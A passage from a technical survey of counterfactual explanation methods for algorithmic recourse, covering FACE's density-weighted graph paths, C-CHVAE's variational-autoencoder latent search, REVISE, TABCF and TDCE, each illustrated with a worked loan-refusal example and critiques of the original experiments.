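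### Why unweighted edges favour sparse regions

It might seem safer to drop the weights and count steps. Many programs do this with k-nearest-neighbour graphs, and Alamgir and von Luxburg proved that it has the opposite effect from the one FACE needs. As the sample grows, the number of steps on the shortest path, suitably scaled, converges to the line integral above with

$$f(p)=p^{1/d}$$

This price rises with density, so the shortest path prefers sparse regions and will even make large detours to reach them.

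The path with the fewest steps through a k-nearest-neighbour graph tends to favour sparse regions, because each record has about the same number of edges wherever it lies. Neighbours are close together in a crowded region, so the steps are short, while in a sparse region they are long. If one region of a plane is 16 times as dense as another, its edges are about a quarter as long, and crossing it takes four times as many steps as covering the same distance in the sparse region. The path with the fewest steps would therefore go around through the sparse region even if that were three times as far. The effect weakens with more features. In 20 dimensions, the same difference in density means that the dense route takes only about 15% more steps.

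Isomap draws a map of the data from path lengths between points. In a test on 2,000 points drawn from two dense squares on a sparse background, it stretched the dense squares and squeezed the sparse area around them when it used an unweighted graph with k = 10.

Weighting each edge by its straight-line length removes the preference for sparse regions but does not create one for dense regions. The path cost then converges to ordinary length. Alamgir and von Luxburg argue that on an ε-graph, density has no effect in the limit for a family of weights that depend only on edge length, because the shortest path uses steps of nearly the full length ε everywhere. With plain distances, density therefore affects the route only by determining which edges exist.

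### Targets and forbidden steps

FACE chooses its target from the records where the model's predicted probability of the favourable class is at least t_p and the estimated density is at least t_d. These thresholds keep the target away from the decision boundary and out of sparse regions, but they apply only to the end of the path. Along the rest of the path, the edge weights discourage sparse regions but do not rule them out.

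A conditions function handles immutable features and other restrictions. It takes two records and returns true if a person could move from one to the other. If sex is immutable, for example, it returns false for any pair of records that differ in sex, and the program removes the edge between them. Users can also add their own restrictions. In one of the paper's examples, a person is unwilling to get divorced, so the program removes the edges that would require a divorce.

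The pseudocode has this test backwards. It leaves out an edge only if the two records are more than ε apart *and* the conditions function returns true. It would therefore join nearby records even when the step is forbidden, and distant records only when the step is forbidden. If the lender's rule is that income can rise by at most 20,000 dollars in one step, the test would link the applicant at (1, 3) directly to (3, 8), which is far away and breaks the rule. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's text describes the opposite and later work follows the text. *FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) adds an edge only if the step is feasible and within ε, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) describes FACE's condition functions as removing invalid transitions.

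Some restrictions also need directed edges. Age can rise but not fall, so a step from one record to another may not be possible in reverse. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe one edge per pair, whereas Fragkathoulas and colleagues use a directed graph. Because the conditions function checks only one step at a time, it can't limit the total change. A rule that allows at most two years per step would still permit a change of twenty years over ten steps.

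### Dijkstra's algorithm and its cost

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the lowest total weight. It starts by giving the applicant's own node a total of 0 and every other node a total of infinity. It then repeatedly selects the unfinalised node with the lowest total, finalises that total, and checks whether going through the node gives any of its neighbours a lower total. A finalised total can never improve later because no edge has a negative weight. FACE returns the candidate target with the lowest total, together with the path to it.

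With |V| nodes and |E| edges, one run of the shortest-path search takes time proportional to |E| + |V| log |V| in the worst case. A single run from the applicant finds the shortest path to every record in the graph, including all the candidate targets, so the upper bound for N records is N², even if every pair shares an edge. Poyiadzi and colleagues say instead that the time grows with the number of candidate targets, and Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza (2025) reason the same way in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* to reach a looser upper bound of N³.

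Building the graph often takes more computing resources than searching it, because the simple procedure compares every pair of records. Valero-Leal and colleagues estimate that a graph of 100,000 records would need close to 80 gigabytes of memory. That is the memory needed to store a number for every pair, and a small ε or k leaves far fewer edges to store. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest building a general graph once, then deleting edges to suit each person. This works for extra restrictions, but a person who wants changes weighted differently, say with a change of job counting double, needs a new graph. Poyiadzi and colleagues also suggest using only a sample of the records, which speeds up the search but makes the counterfactuals less accurate.

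### The refused loan as a graph

In the loan example, with ε = 2.3 and straight-line distances as edge weights, only five pairs among the seven records are close enough to share an edge. These edges form a single chain along the band.

| Step | Length | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) to (3, 3) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (3, 3) to (5, 3.5) | 2.06 | 4.06 |
| (5, 3.5) to (7, 4.5) | 2.24 | 6.30 |
| (7, 4.5) to (8, 6) | 1.80 | 8.10 |
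| (8, 6) to (8, 8) | 2.00 | 10.10 |

The first approved record on the chain is (8, 6), so FACE returns it, with a path length of 8.10. The isolated record (3, 8) is closer to the applicant in a straight line (5.39 versus 7.62), but no edge leads to it, so its path length stays infinite.

The advice is much more demanding than DiCE's (1, 6), because it requires the same income and seven more years in the job. The path also follows the way income tends to change in these data, staying at 30,000 for two years, reaching 35,000 after four years and 45,000 after six, and then rising to 60,000. The last step crosses the approval threshold about a third of the way along, near (7.3, 5). FACE can't stop there because it can return only existing records. A larger file would probably include someone nearer the crossing point.

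The probability threshold, t_p, can change which record FACE selects. The record at (8, 6) has a score of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73. With t_p at 0.75, the value Poyiadzi and colleagues use, this record no longer qualifies, and FACE selects (8, 8) instead, which requires another 20,000 dollars of income.

With plain distances, only ε keeps the outlier at (3, 8) out of reach. At ε = 5, a path through (3, 3) reaches it with a total distance of 7.0, and FACE would return that record instead. Density weights give some protection. A kernel estimate with a bandwidth of 1 puts the density halfway between the applicant and (3, 8) at about 0.002, compared with 0.025 to 0.031 at the midpoints of the steps along the band. With −log as the weight function, the direct jump to (3, 8) has a total weight of 33.9, compared with 29.1 for the path along the band to (8, 6). FACE therefore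 chooses the path along the band even if every pair of records shares an edge.

An applicant who is an outlier has the opposite problem, because no edges lead away from them. *DCFO* (2025) tried using FACE to explain why an algorithm had labelled certain points as outliers, after converting the outlier scores into the probabilities FACE needs. FACE produced no valid counterfactuals, since isolated points typically have no dense path to the rest of the data.

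### The original experiments

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial data set with two features and on images of handwritten digits. In the artificial data, one class has 200 points in a long strip, and the other has 200 points in a second strip and 100 in a separate cluster. They trained a small neural network on these points and drew the five shortest paths from one starting point, using −log as the weight function and a probability threshold of 0.75.

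For each of the three kinds of graph, Poyiadzi and colleagues started with a strict setting and relaxed it. With kernel density weights, they found no path at ε = 0.25, a path they considered good at ε = 0.5, and a bad one at a larger value. The ε-graph behaved similarly. For the k-nearest-neighbour graph, they relaxed k and ε together, from k = 2 and ε = 0.25 through k = 4 and ε = 0.35 to k = 10 and ε = 0.8. They propose the same procedure for real use, starting with a restrictive graph and loosening it until a counterfactual appears. The plots show that FACE can follow a strip of data where Wachter and colleagues' method ends up in empty space. But they judged the paths good or bad by looking at the plots, and the right setting is obvious from a plot in two dimensions but would not be with twenty features.

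For its image experiment, the FACE paper used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a k-nearest-neighbour graph with k = 50. The search started from two images of a zero, with an eight as the target. Both paths passed through a series of gradually changing zeros before reaching an eight. They illustrate well that a path through real records can look smooth, but they are only two examples, and unlike recourse, they don't involve steps that a person has to carry out.

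The paper has no quantitative comparison on real tabular data, such as loan or income records, even though loan applicants are its running example. Poyiadzi and colleagues left it to future work to check whether the suggested changes match the ones people really make, and whether the path itself is useful to the person who receives it.

### Local graphs and graphs for groups

The shortest path can depend heavily on one record. In the loan example, deleting (5, 3.5) breaks the chain and leaves the applicant with no recourse. *Enhancing Counterfactual Explanation Search with Diffusion Distance and Directional Coherence* (2024) proposes replacing the shortest path with diffusion distance, which is small when many short routes connect two points. A stray record between two clusters then has little influence, so the measure should be more robust to noise. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through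 Counterfactual Path Geometry* (2023) also compares several paths, and argues that a deliberate detour may sometimes serve a person better than the shortest path.

Small, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, avoid building a graph of the whole data set. Two of them had also worked on FACE. They object that a small ε excludes people in sparse regions and breaks the journey into a great many steps. Their method, LocalFACE, has three stages:

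- It looks for a counterfactual by examining the nearest records at each step and moving partway towards one that is close and has a high predicted probability of the favourable class. Recent steps also influence the direction.
- Once it has a counterfactual, it builds a small graph by adding records that lie in the right direction and have dense data along the way.
- It runs a shortest-path search on that small graph.

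An edge in this graph can be long if the density along it is high enough. Small and colleagues check the density at several points on the line, whereas FACE's kernel version checks only the midpoint. The search can also move slightly away from existing records, so the counterfactual it reaches may be synthetic.

The LocalFACE paper tests the method on a model that predicts whether patients are ready to leave intensive care. LocalFACE found a path for all 2,806 patients in the test set, in 0.453 seconds on average. One patient with a fever received a path that lowered their temperature and weaned them off mechanical ventilation, which makes clinical sense. Another path required the patient to have spent less time in intensive care so far, which is impossible, and briefly put them back on a breathing tube. The paper does not run FACE on the same patients, so it doesn't show how much better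 or worse the local search's paths are.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues use the whole graph but look for a few counterfactuals that can serve a large group of people. They show that the conditions function can split the graph into separate components. If race is immutable, no edge joins people of different races, so a person can reach only the approved records in their own component. In Adult-Income, after leaving out anyone with no reachable counterfactual, they needed nine counterfactuals to cover every woman predicted to have a low income, and seven of those were for the component of Black women. That component also had the largest distance between a woman and her counterfactual. They chose ε as the smallest value that left few records unconnected, a more systematic rule than relaxing it until a path appears.

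The papers by Small and colleagues and by Fragkathoulas and colleagues both print an edge weight that multiplies distance by density. This makes shortest paths favour sparse regions, as Alamgir and von Luxburg found in unweighted graphs, although the weight is meant to favour dense ones. The error may not have affected the results, because Small and colleagues also offer a weight that uses density only as a cut-off, and Fragkathoulas and colleagues' main fairness analysis measures the effort of recourse by straight-line distance.

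### Searching a learned density instead of a graph

Later mathematical work studies how closely paths through a graph approximate the true shortest path. It mostly uses the Fermat distance, which weights the length of a path by a negative power of the density, such as 1/p. Unlike −log p, this weight is always positive, and rescaling all the features multiplies every path's weighted length by the same number, so the shortest path stays the same. *Nonhomogeneous Euclidean first-passage percolation and distance learning* (2018) proves that a version computed from samples converges to the true Fermat distance once suitably scaled.

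Graph paths can converge very slowly to the true shortest paths. In *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching*, Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues (2024) compared the two on five generated two-dimensional data sets with known densities. When the edge weights came from distances between neighbours, the paths improved extremely slowly as the sample grew, even for a simple bell-shaped distribution. The same kind of graph converged quickly when the weights came from the true density. A normalising flow, a neural network that learns a density by reshaping a simple distribution into the shape of the data, did almost as well as the true density. The main weakness in two dimensions was therefore the density estimate.

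Adding features caused a different problem. When they extended one data set to 25 dimensions, with 200,000 samples, every graph method got rapidly worse, even the one that used the true density. In that many dimensions, hardly any records lie near the ideal path, so a path that has to pass through records becomes jagged. They weight steps differently from FACE, but the same reasoning applies to any method that can move only from record to record. Their results also suggest that FACE's kernel density version is a better choice than the neighbour-based ones, at least with few features.

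Valero-Leal and colleagues drop the graph for this kind of reason, and because it requires access to the training records. Their method, DAACE, learns a density p from the data and then searches for a path of one to four straight segments, which can run anywhere in feature space. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates a population of candidate solutions, moves the corners and the endpoint to minimise the integral of −log p along the path, subject to thresholds on density and predicted probability like those in FACE. A penalty setting gives sparse regions more weight. DAACE uses a normalising flow for the density. A variant called BayesACE uses a Bayesian network, which represents dependencies between features as arrows in a diagram that a person can inspect.

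DAACE and BayesACE were compared with FACE on 15 synthetic data sets with 4 to 54 features. The data came from known densities, so every path could be scored by its true cost. Each algorithm produced 5,400 counterfactuals. DAACE found paths with significantly lower costs than FACE, even when FACE had the true density and DAACE only a learned one. Its counterfactuals were also closer to the factual. BayesACE had a median standardised cost of −0.07, compared with 0.08 for FACE with a learned density, but the difference was not statistically significant. BayesACE did better than FACE at low penalties and worse at high ones.

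The FACE baseline was unusual. Its graph had only 1,000 randomly drawn records, very few for data with dozens of features. With ε set to infinity, every pair of records shared an edge, and only the penalty discouraged long jumps. This removed the cut-off that largely determines the path in the loan example. The ε-graph version did badly, generally finding higher-cost paths than Wachter and colleagues' method, which ignores density altogether. DAACE also had an advantage by design, because it can place the corners of its path anywhere, while FACE must use records. The experiment is good evidence that a continuous search can find lower-cost paths than a small graph, but little evidence of how FACE would perform with many records and a well-chosen ε.

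In tests of DAACE and BayesACE, a straight line from the factual to the counterfactual was enough at the lowest penalty, and a path with one corner generally gave the best results. Density may bend the best path less than FACE's two-dimensional pictures suggest, though it can still influence which endpoint has the shortest density-weighted path.

DAACE's search took significantly longer than searching an existing graph, but DAACE was faster than the density-based versions of FACE when the time to build the graph was included in each explanation. A lender answering many applicants from the same dataset would build the graph once, so the first comparison is more relevant to recourse, unless the graph is too large to keep in memory.

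They also tried BayesACE and FACE on real data, the Environmental Protection Agency's environmental and social measurements for 3,142 US counties. Each method looked for changes that would improve a county's environmental quality by two categories out of seven. BayesACE found better-scoring paths at penalties of 3 and 5, and FACE at 10 and 15. The true density is unknown here, so they scored the paths with the same normalising flow that had supplied FACE's edge weights, which probably helped FACE. Whether the density is known or estimated, the score measures how well a path follows the data. No county has followed one of these paths, so the experiment cannot show whether better-scoring paths are easier to carry out.

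## C-CHVAE: searching the latent space of a variational autoencoder

FACE can only recommend that an applicant move to a profile already in the dataset, and when there are many features, the records lie far apart. Pawelczyk and colleagues' C-CHVAE learns from the records how features vary together, then generates new profiles that resemble the existing records.

### Encoder, decoder and the evidence lower bound

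An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns a record x into a code z, which has fewer numbers than the record has features, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the record from the code. Because the code is short, the networks can do this well only by using patterns in the data. For example, if income rises with years in a job, one number can represent both.

An ordinary autoencoder learns to decode only the codes of its training records, which may have large gaps between them. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), decoding a point from such a gap produces meaningless output, so a search through the codes could easily go wrong. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces this problem by giving each record a small cloud of codes, with a mean and a spread in each dimension. During training, the decoder has to rebuild each record from a code drawn at random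 from its cloud. Training also pulls all the clouds towards a preset distribution called the prior, usually a bell curve centred on zero. Neighbouring codes should then decode to similar profiles.

The quantity that training maximises is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\text{ELBO}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x|z)\bigr]-\text{KL}\bigl[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr]$$

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes for record x, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to the record given code z, and p(z) is the prior. The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the record more accurately. If the decoder models its output as a normal distribution with fixed variance, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising the squared error.

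The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from the prior. For a one-dimensional cloud with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it equals

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\bigr)$$

This is zero when the cloud matches the prior and about 1.8 for a cloud centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, so very precise codes carry a penalty. Without this penalty, the clouds could shrink to points, leaving an ordinary autoencoder.

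The "evidence" is log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model gives to a record. Computing it directly would mean summing over every possible code, which is usually infeasible. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the identity

$$\log p(x)=\text{ELBO}(x)+\text{KL}\bigl[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\bigr]$$

where p(z|x) is the exact distribution of the codes that could have produced the record. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the evidence. Raising the ELBO must make the record more probable, bring the encoder's cloud closer to the exact distribution, or both.

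### What the name stands for

C-CHVAE is short for Counterfactual Conditional Heterogeneous Variational Autoencoder. (The documentation for one software version, *CCHVAE*, gives the H as "hierarchical", which also fits the network but is not the original meaning.)

The "conditional" in C-CHVAE refers to conditioning on immutable features. Pawelczyk and colleagues split each record into an immutable part, xᵖ, and a free part, xᶠ. They train the VAE to model the free features of people who share the same immutable ones. The encoder reads both parts, but the decoder produces only the free part, and the program copies the applicant's immutable features into every candidate. A counterfactual therefore cannot change the applicant's race if the user has declared race immutable.

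Conditioning should also make the free features suit the person, since a typical income at 22 differs from a typical income at 60. This works reliably only if the decoder receives the immutable features along with the code. The paper's main equation for the decoder includes them, but in the search objective the decoder receives only the code. Then a change to the code could produce the finances of a typical 60-year-old while the age in the profile stayed at 22.

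"Heterogeneous" means that the VAE can handle different types of feature. C-CHVAE adapts HI-VAE, which Nazabal, Olmos and colleagues described in *Handling Incomplete Heterogeneous Data using VAEs* (2018). HI-VAE gives each feature a probability distribution, or likelihood, suited to its type.

| Type of feature | Likelihood | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any real number | Normal | Yearly change in savings |
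| Positive amount | Log-normal | Monthly income |
| Count | Poisson | Number of open credit lines |
| Unordered category | Multinomial logit | Occupation |
| Ordered category | Ordinal logit | Level of education |

With these choices the decoder can't produce a negative income, but each likelihood rules out only some impossible values. For example, Pawelczyk and colleagues used a log-normal likelihood for the percentage of a person's accounts with a balance in one data set, even though a log-normal value can exceed 100. For features with fixed limits, they suggest a truncated normal or a beta distribution.

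HI-VAE uses one shared network to turn the code into an intermediate representation, and small networks to convert that into the individual features. A separate decoder network for every feature would make it harder to learn how features vary together. HI-VAE also rescales numerical features so that those with large values, such as income, do not dominate training. When Nazabal and colleagues left out the rescaling, the gradients became infinite on a credit-default data set.

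Both designs use a mixture of several bell curves as the prior, which lets the codes form clusters. Nazabal and colleagues adopted it because a single bell curve can make the KL penalty so strong that the codes carry little information. Pawelczyk and colleagues hope the clusters will group similar people, so that the search starts among similar alternatives.

### The smallest shift that changes the decision

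The VAE learns from the records alone, without using the lender's classifier. C-CHVAE then looks for the smallest shift in the applicant's code that leads to a different decision:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f\bigl(g(m(x)+\delta),\,x^p\bigr)\neq f(x)$$

Here m is the encoder, g the decoder, f the classifier, and δ the shift. C-CHVAE minimises the distance between codes, whereas Wachter and colleagues minimise the distance between profiles. Pawelczyk and colleagues count it as an advantage that nobody has to decide how far apart two occupations are. But the training does not make the distance between codes reflect the effort a change takes. Two occupations may have neighbouring codes because the people in them have similar incomes and debts, even if moving from one to the other takes years of study.

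The search works outwards from the applicant's code:

1. Encode the applicant and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw random codes from the shell between distances r and r + Δr from the applicant's code.
3. Decode each one, add the applicant's immutable features, and ask the classifier for a decision.
4. If any candidates succeed, return the one whose code is nearest to the applicant's.
5. Otherwise, increase r by Δr and repeat, stopping without an answer if the search leaves the range of the training codes.

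(The printed pseudocode draws from a shell between r and Δr, which would be empty from the third round on. This is presumably a misprint for r + Δr.)

The search needs only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients, so it also works with models such as random forests. But random sampling can miss a small favourable region, especially when the codes have many dimensions. The program draws a direction and a distance at random, which suits a search for the nearest counterfactual because it puts more samples near the shell's inner edge than sampling evenly by volume would. In six dimensions, the inner half of the first shell, measured by radius, contains only 1/64 of the volume but receives half the samples.

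The stopping rule is weak because it compares a candidate code only with the smallest and largest training codes, which together define a box. The search does not check how many training codes lie near the candidate. If the codes form separate clusters, as the mixture prior encourages, the box may include the gaps between them. Wachter and colleagues' method had the same problem when it suggested (1, 5) even with each feature limited to its observed range.

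### The refused loan on a line of codes

Seven records are far too few to train a VAE, so the loan example uses an idealised decoder with a one-dimensional code. The decoder places the six records in the main band at z = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and joins them with straight lines. The applicant, (1, 3), is at z = 0, and each shell is 1 wide.

| Distance from the applicant's code | Decoded profiles | Decision |
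|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (1, 3) to (3, 3) | All refused |
| 1 to 2 | (3, 3) to (5, 3.5) | All refused |
| 2 to 3 | (5, 3.5) to (7, 4.5) | All refused |
| 3 to 4 | (7, 4.5) to (8, 6) | Approved beyond 3.33 |

The shells also extend to negative codes, but these lie outside the training range, so the example discards them. The pseudocode doesn't cover the case where only part of a shell is in range.

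Between z = 3 and z = 4, the income is 4.5 + 1.5(z − 3), which passes 5 at z = 3.33. The smallest valid shift is therefore just above 3.33, and the decoded profile is about (7.33, 5). A random search gets close to this point without hitting it. If ten of the sampled codes succeed, the nearest is at about 3.39 on average, which decodes to (7.39, 5.09).

The applicant would need about 20,000 dollars more income and a little over six more years in the job. Nobody in the data has this profile, but it lies on the line between two people in the data. FACE's path crosses the approval threshold at the same point but has to continue to the record at (8, 6), so C-CHVAE's suggestion requires a smaller change than FACE's. DiCE's first suggestion, (1, 6), requires 10,000 dollars more income than C-CHVAE's but no extra years in the job.

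The nearest profile C-CHVAE finds is right next to the decision boundary, as in Wachter and colleagues' method. Classifiers tend to be less reliable there, and the objective includes no safety margin. A lender could add one by accepting only candidates with a score above, say, 0.5.

With two or more dimensions, the search can go in many directions, and the spacing of the codes can determine which direction leads to the nearest approval. This possible problem does not appear with the one-dimensional code, where stretching or squeezing the line would not change which approved profile comes first, as long as the records stayed in the same order.

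### Changes that come from reconstruction

The decoder rebuilds all the free features, so its output can differ from the applicant's profile even when the code is unchanged. For example, another refused applicant has eight years in the job and an income of 49,000 dollars, or (8, 4.9). This profile lies slightly off the line of decoded profiles, and the nearest point on the line is about (7.49, 5.24). If the encoder mapped the applicant to that point's code, the decoded profile would be approved without any shift in the code.

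C-CHVAE would count this as a success, because it compares the decision on the decoded profile with the decision on the original one. The applicant would learn that they need about 3,400 dollars more income and half a year *less* in the job, when a raise of just over 1,000 dollars would be enough. The search minimises the size of the shift, which doesn't show that some of the changes are unnecessary.

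*TABCF* (Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues, 2024) reports that C-CHVAE changed every numerical feature for nearly every person in tests on five data sets. The decoder's reconstruction probably contributes to this, but Wachter and colleagues' method, which has no decoder, did the same in those tests.

A program could restore the original value wherever a change is small and unnecessary, as DiCE does, but the resulting profile would mix original and decoded values in a combination the decoder might never produce. A more accurate autoencoder would reduce the unnecessary changes themselves, while a badly fitted one also undermines the claim that the decoded profiles are realistic.

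### Outliers, connectedness and percentile shifts

Pawelczyk and colleagues judge their counterfactuals by three kinds of measure. They take two of them from Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*. One is a check for outliers:

$$P(c)=\frac{d(c,a)}{\min_{b\neq a} d(a,b)}$$

Here c is the counterfactual, and a is the nearest record that the model correctly classifies as favourable. The denominator is the distance from a to the nearest other record b of the same kind. A score of about 1 means that c is about as close to a as b is. Both papers call this measure "proximity", although most others use the word for closeness to the factual. The measure is the local outlier factor (LOF), a standard outlier score, calculated with a single neighbour. On a data set of iris flowers, Laugel and colleagues found that one method's counterfactual scored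 0.82 and another's scored 12.98 for the same flower.

The score can mislead when it relies on a single neighbour. Suppose all three approved borrowers in the loan example repaid, so the model classified them correctly. C-CHVAE's (7.33, 5) is 1.2 from (8, 6), whose nearest approved neighbour is 2 away, so it scores 0.60. DiCE's (1, 6) is 2.8 from the isolated (3, 8), whose nearest approved neighbour is 5 away, so it scores 0.57. The lower score makes DiCE's profile look slightly more typical, but only because the approved borrower nearest to it is an outlier.

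The other measure from Laugel and colleagues is connectedness. A counterfactual is connected if a chain of points, all classified favourably and each less than ε from the next, links it to a correctly classified record. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* calls such a counterfactual "justified". The test is meant to detect pockets that are classified favourably although they contain no training data. When Laugel and colleagues deliberately configured a classifier to produce such pockets, 17.8% of the counterfactuals in their test were unconnected.

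This definition makes the test trivial for a linear classifier. In the loan example, the model approves every point with an income above 5, so a straight line from (1, 6) to any approved record passes only through approved points. Dividing the line into short enough steps satisfies the definition for any ε.

The test is more informative if the chain can pass only through existing records. C-CHVAE's profile is then connected once ε exceeds 1.2, and (1, 6) is connected once ε exceeds 2.8. Pawelczyk and colleagues presumably used a version like this, because they found clear differences between methods even with logistic regression, a linear model. Laugel and colleagues suggest a similar calculation with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points into clusters.

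The third kind of measure, which Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced, is the percentile shift. It estimates how difficult a change is from how far it moves a person within the population:

$$\text{total shift}=\sum_k\bigl|Q_k(c_k)-Q_k(x_k)\bigr|$$

Here Q_k(v) is the share of people whose value for feature k is at most v, and the sum covers the free features. The maximum shift is the largest single difference in the sum. The three methods' suggestions for the refused applicant give the following results, in percentile points.

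| Suggested profile | Total shift | Maximum shift |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE, (1, 6) | 43 | 43 |
| C-CHVAE, (7.33, 5) | 86 | 57 |
| FACE, (8, 6) | 129 | 86 |

An extra 10,000 dollars of income therefore counts as a larger change where many people have incomes in that range than where few do. But like the MAD, the measure is based on differences between people and does not capture how hard it is for one person to change.

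### The original experiments

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE with three other methods. AR, Ustun and colleagues' method for linear models, uses integer programming to find low-effort changes. Growing Spheres (GS) samples widening shells around a person's original feature values. HCLS looks for the profile with the highest probability of a favourable decision within a set limit on changes. The comparison with GS is the most informative because C-CHVAE runs a similar search on latent codes.

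They first tested the methods on 10,000 artificial points in three round clusters. The classifier approved any point whose second feature was above 6, so only one feature affected the decision, as in the loan example. For points in the lower-right cluster, AR and GS raised the second feature and left the first almost unchanged. This put the counterfactuals in the upper-right corner, where there were no data. Most of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were in dense regions.

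The codes also formed three clusters, and the codes of C-CHVAE's counterfactuals fell mostly in the two that produced data near the decision boundary. The test shows that the mechanism works under easy conditions, with plenty of data, two features and clearly separated clusters.

The other artificial data set was two half-moons, with the second feature rounded into 19 categories. This left the data in scattered fragments. Among 25 counterfactuals from each method, AR used only the 1st and 9th categories, while GS used every category. C-CHVAE used the 1st, 9th and 19th, which Pawelczyk and colleagues considered correct. A search that treats category numbers as quantities can end up in categories with no suitable data, and a decoder trained on the records is less likely to do so.

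They also used two real data sets. Give Me Some Credit records whether borrowers fell into financial distress within two years, and HELOC records whether US homeowners repaid a line of credit secured on their home. C-CHVAE could not change age or number of dependants in Give Me Some Credit, or three features of the credit history in HELOC. The codes had six dimensions for Give Me Some Credit and ten for HELOC. The prior for HELOC had only one component, so the good results there cannot come from the mixture.

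On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE outperformed the other methods on the outlier score by up to 20 percentage points, and on connectedness by a margin that grew as ε increased. GS and AR performed almost identically, and HCLS performed worst. On HELOC, C-CHVAE did best on both measures at every setting tested.

In return, people would have to make larger changes to follow C-CHVAE's suggestions. On Give Me Some Credit, its total and maximum percentile shifts were both higher than those of the other methods. On HELOC, its maximum shift tended to be higher. In the loan example, C-CHVAE's profile is more typical than DiCE's but has twice the total shift.

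The comparison with AR and GS is reasonably fair, because C-CHVAE, AR and GS all explained a logistic regression. HCLS explained support vector machines, and its poor results may partly reflect its settings, which had to include a permitted direction of change for every free feature. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that these directions must be chosen with great care. None of the three competitors models how features vary together, so the experiments show that modelling this helps, but not that a VAE is the best way to do it. Comparing C-CHVAE with FACE would have been a stronger test.

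### REVISE and later generators

A similar method, REVISE, appeared independently in July 2019, from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. It also starts from the applicant's code in a trained VAE, but moves the code by gradient descent to reduce

$$\ell\bigl(f(g(z)),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c\bigl(x,g(z)\bigr)$$

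where ℓ is a prediction loss and c is the distance between the original profile and the decoded one. The search stops when the model gives the favourable decision. REVISE therefore minimises changes to the features themselves, including those caused by reconstruction, whereas C-CHVAE minimises the change in the code. The drawback is that REVISE needs a differentiable classifier.

Gradient descent can also get stuck where random sampling does not. With the idealised loan decoder, moving from z = 0 to z = 1 changes only the years in the job. The prediction loss stays the same while the distance rises, so REVISE would never leave z = 0. C-CHVAE keeps widening the shells it samples from, so it eventually searches beyond z = 1. A real decoder is smoother, so the gradient would seldom be exactly zero, but it could still point the wrong way.

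In tests on credit-card clients who a linear classifier predicted would default, REVISE changed a median of nine features, compared with two for Ustun and colleagues' method. As λ increased from 0.00001 to 10, the average distance between the original and suggested profiles stayed between 3,607 and 3,608, while the average shift in the code grew about seventyfold. Nearly all the distance most likely came from reconstruction error, although Joshi and colleagues do not discuss this.

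Their examples also show that a decoder does not guarantee consistent profiles. Joshi and colleagues point out a contradiction in one suggestion, which gave a client a most recent bill of about 2,060 but a highest bill over the past six months of about 1,549. Ustun and colleagues' method avoided this by leaving both bills unchanged, but its suggestion for the same client was to raise their latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and change their marital status.

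Two of C-CHVAE's developers, Broelemann and Kasneci, returned to latent search with Zhao in *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space* (2023). Panagiotou and colleagues replaced the generator itself. Their method, TABCF, uses a VAE with transformers, networks that learn how each part of an input relates to every other part. TABCF turns each feature into a vector, and the transformer layers combine these vectors into a code. It then searches by gradient descent, penalizing both the distance between profiles and the distance between codes.

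TABCF's other main change is to use Gumbel-softmax for categorical features. This technique gives the classifier a definite category but calculates gradients from the underlying probabilities, so small changes can accumulate until the category switches. Many gradient-based programs instead round categorical features after every step, which erases small changes before they can build up.

During training, TABCF gradually lowers the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.00001, which prioritizes accurate reconstruction over a regular latent space. This should reduce unnecessary changes, though it may leave larger gaps between latent codes. Panagiotou and colleagues leave immutable features to future work, so TABCF, unlike C-CHVAE, does not condition on them.

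Diffusion models do not use a compressed code and learn to generate data by gradually removing noise. *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2025) describes TDCE, a method that adds noise to the applicant's profile and then removes it over a fixed number of steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient steers the profile towards the favourable class. TDCE also uses Gumbel-softmax for categories. Like REVISE and TABCF, it needs a differentiable classifier, so it cannot directly explain a random forest as C-CHVAE can.

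In TDCE, Zhang and colleagues insert a suitably noisy copy of the original immutable features at every denoising step, so that the other features can adapt to them, and restore the exact values at the end. Restoring the values only at the end could produce an unrealistic combination, because the other features would have been generated alongside different values.

Noise also erases details of the applicant's profile, so the method needs a way to keep the result close to the original. The paper's formula for numerical features includes a term for this, but its pseudocode omits it. Zhang and colleagues say they are willing to accept larger changes in return for more valid and realistic profiles.

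## What each method assumes about the data

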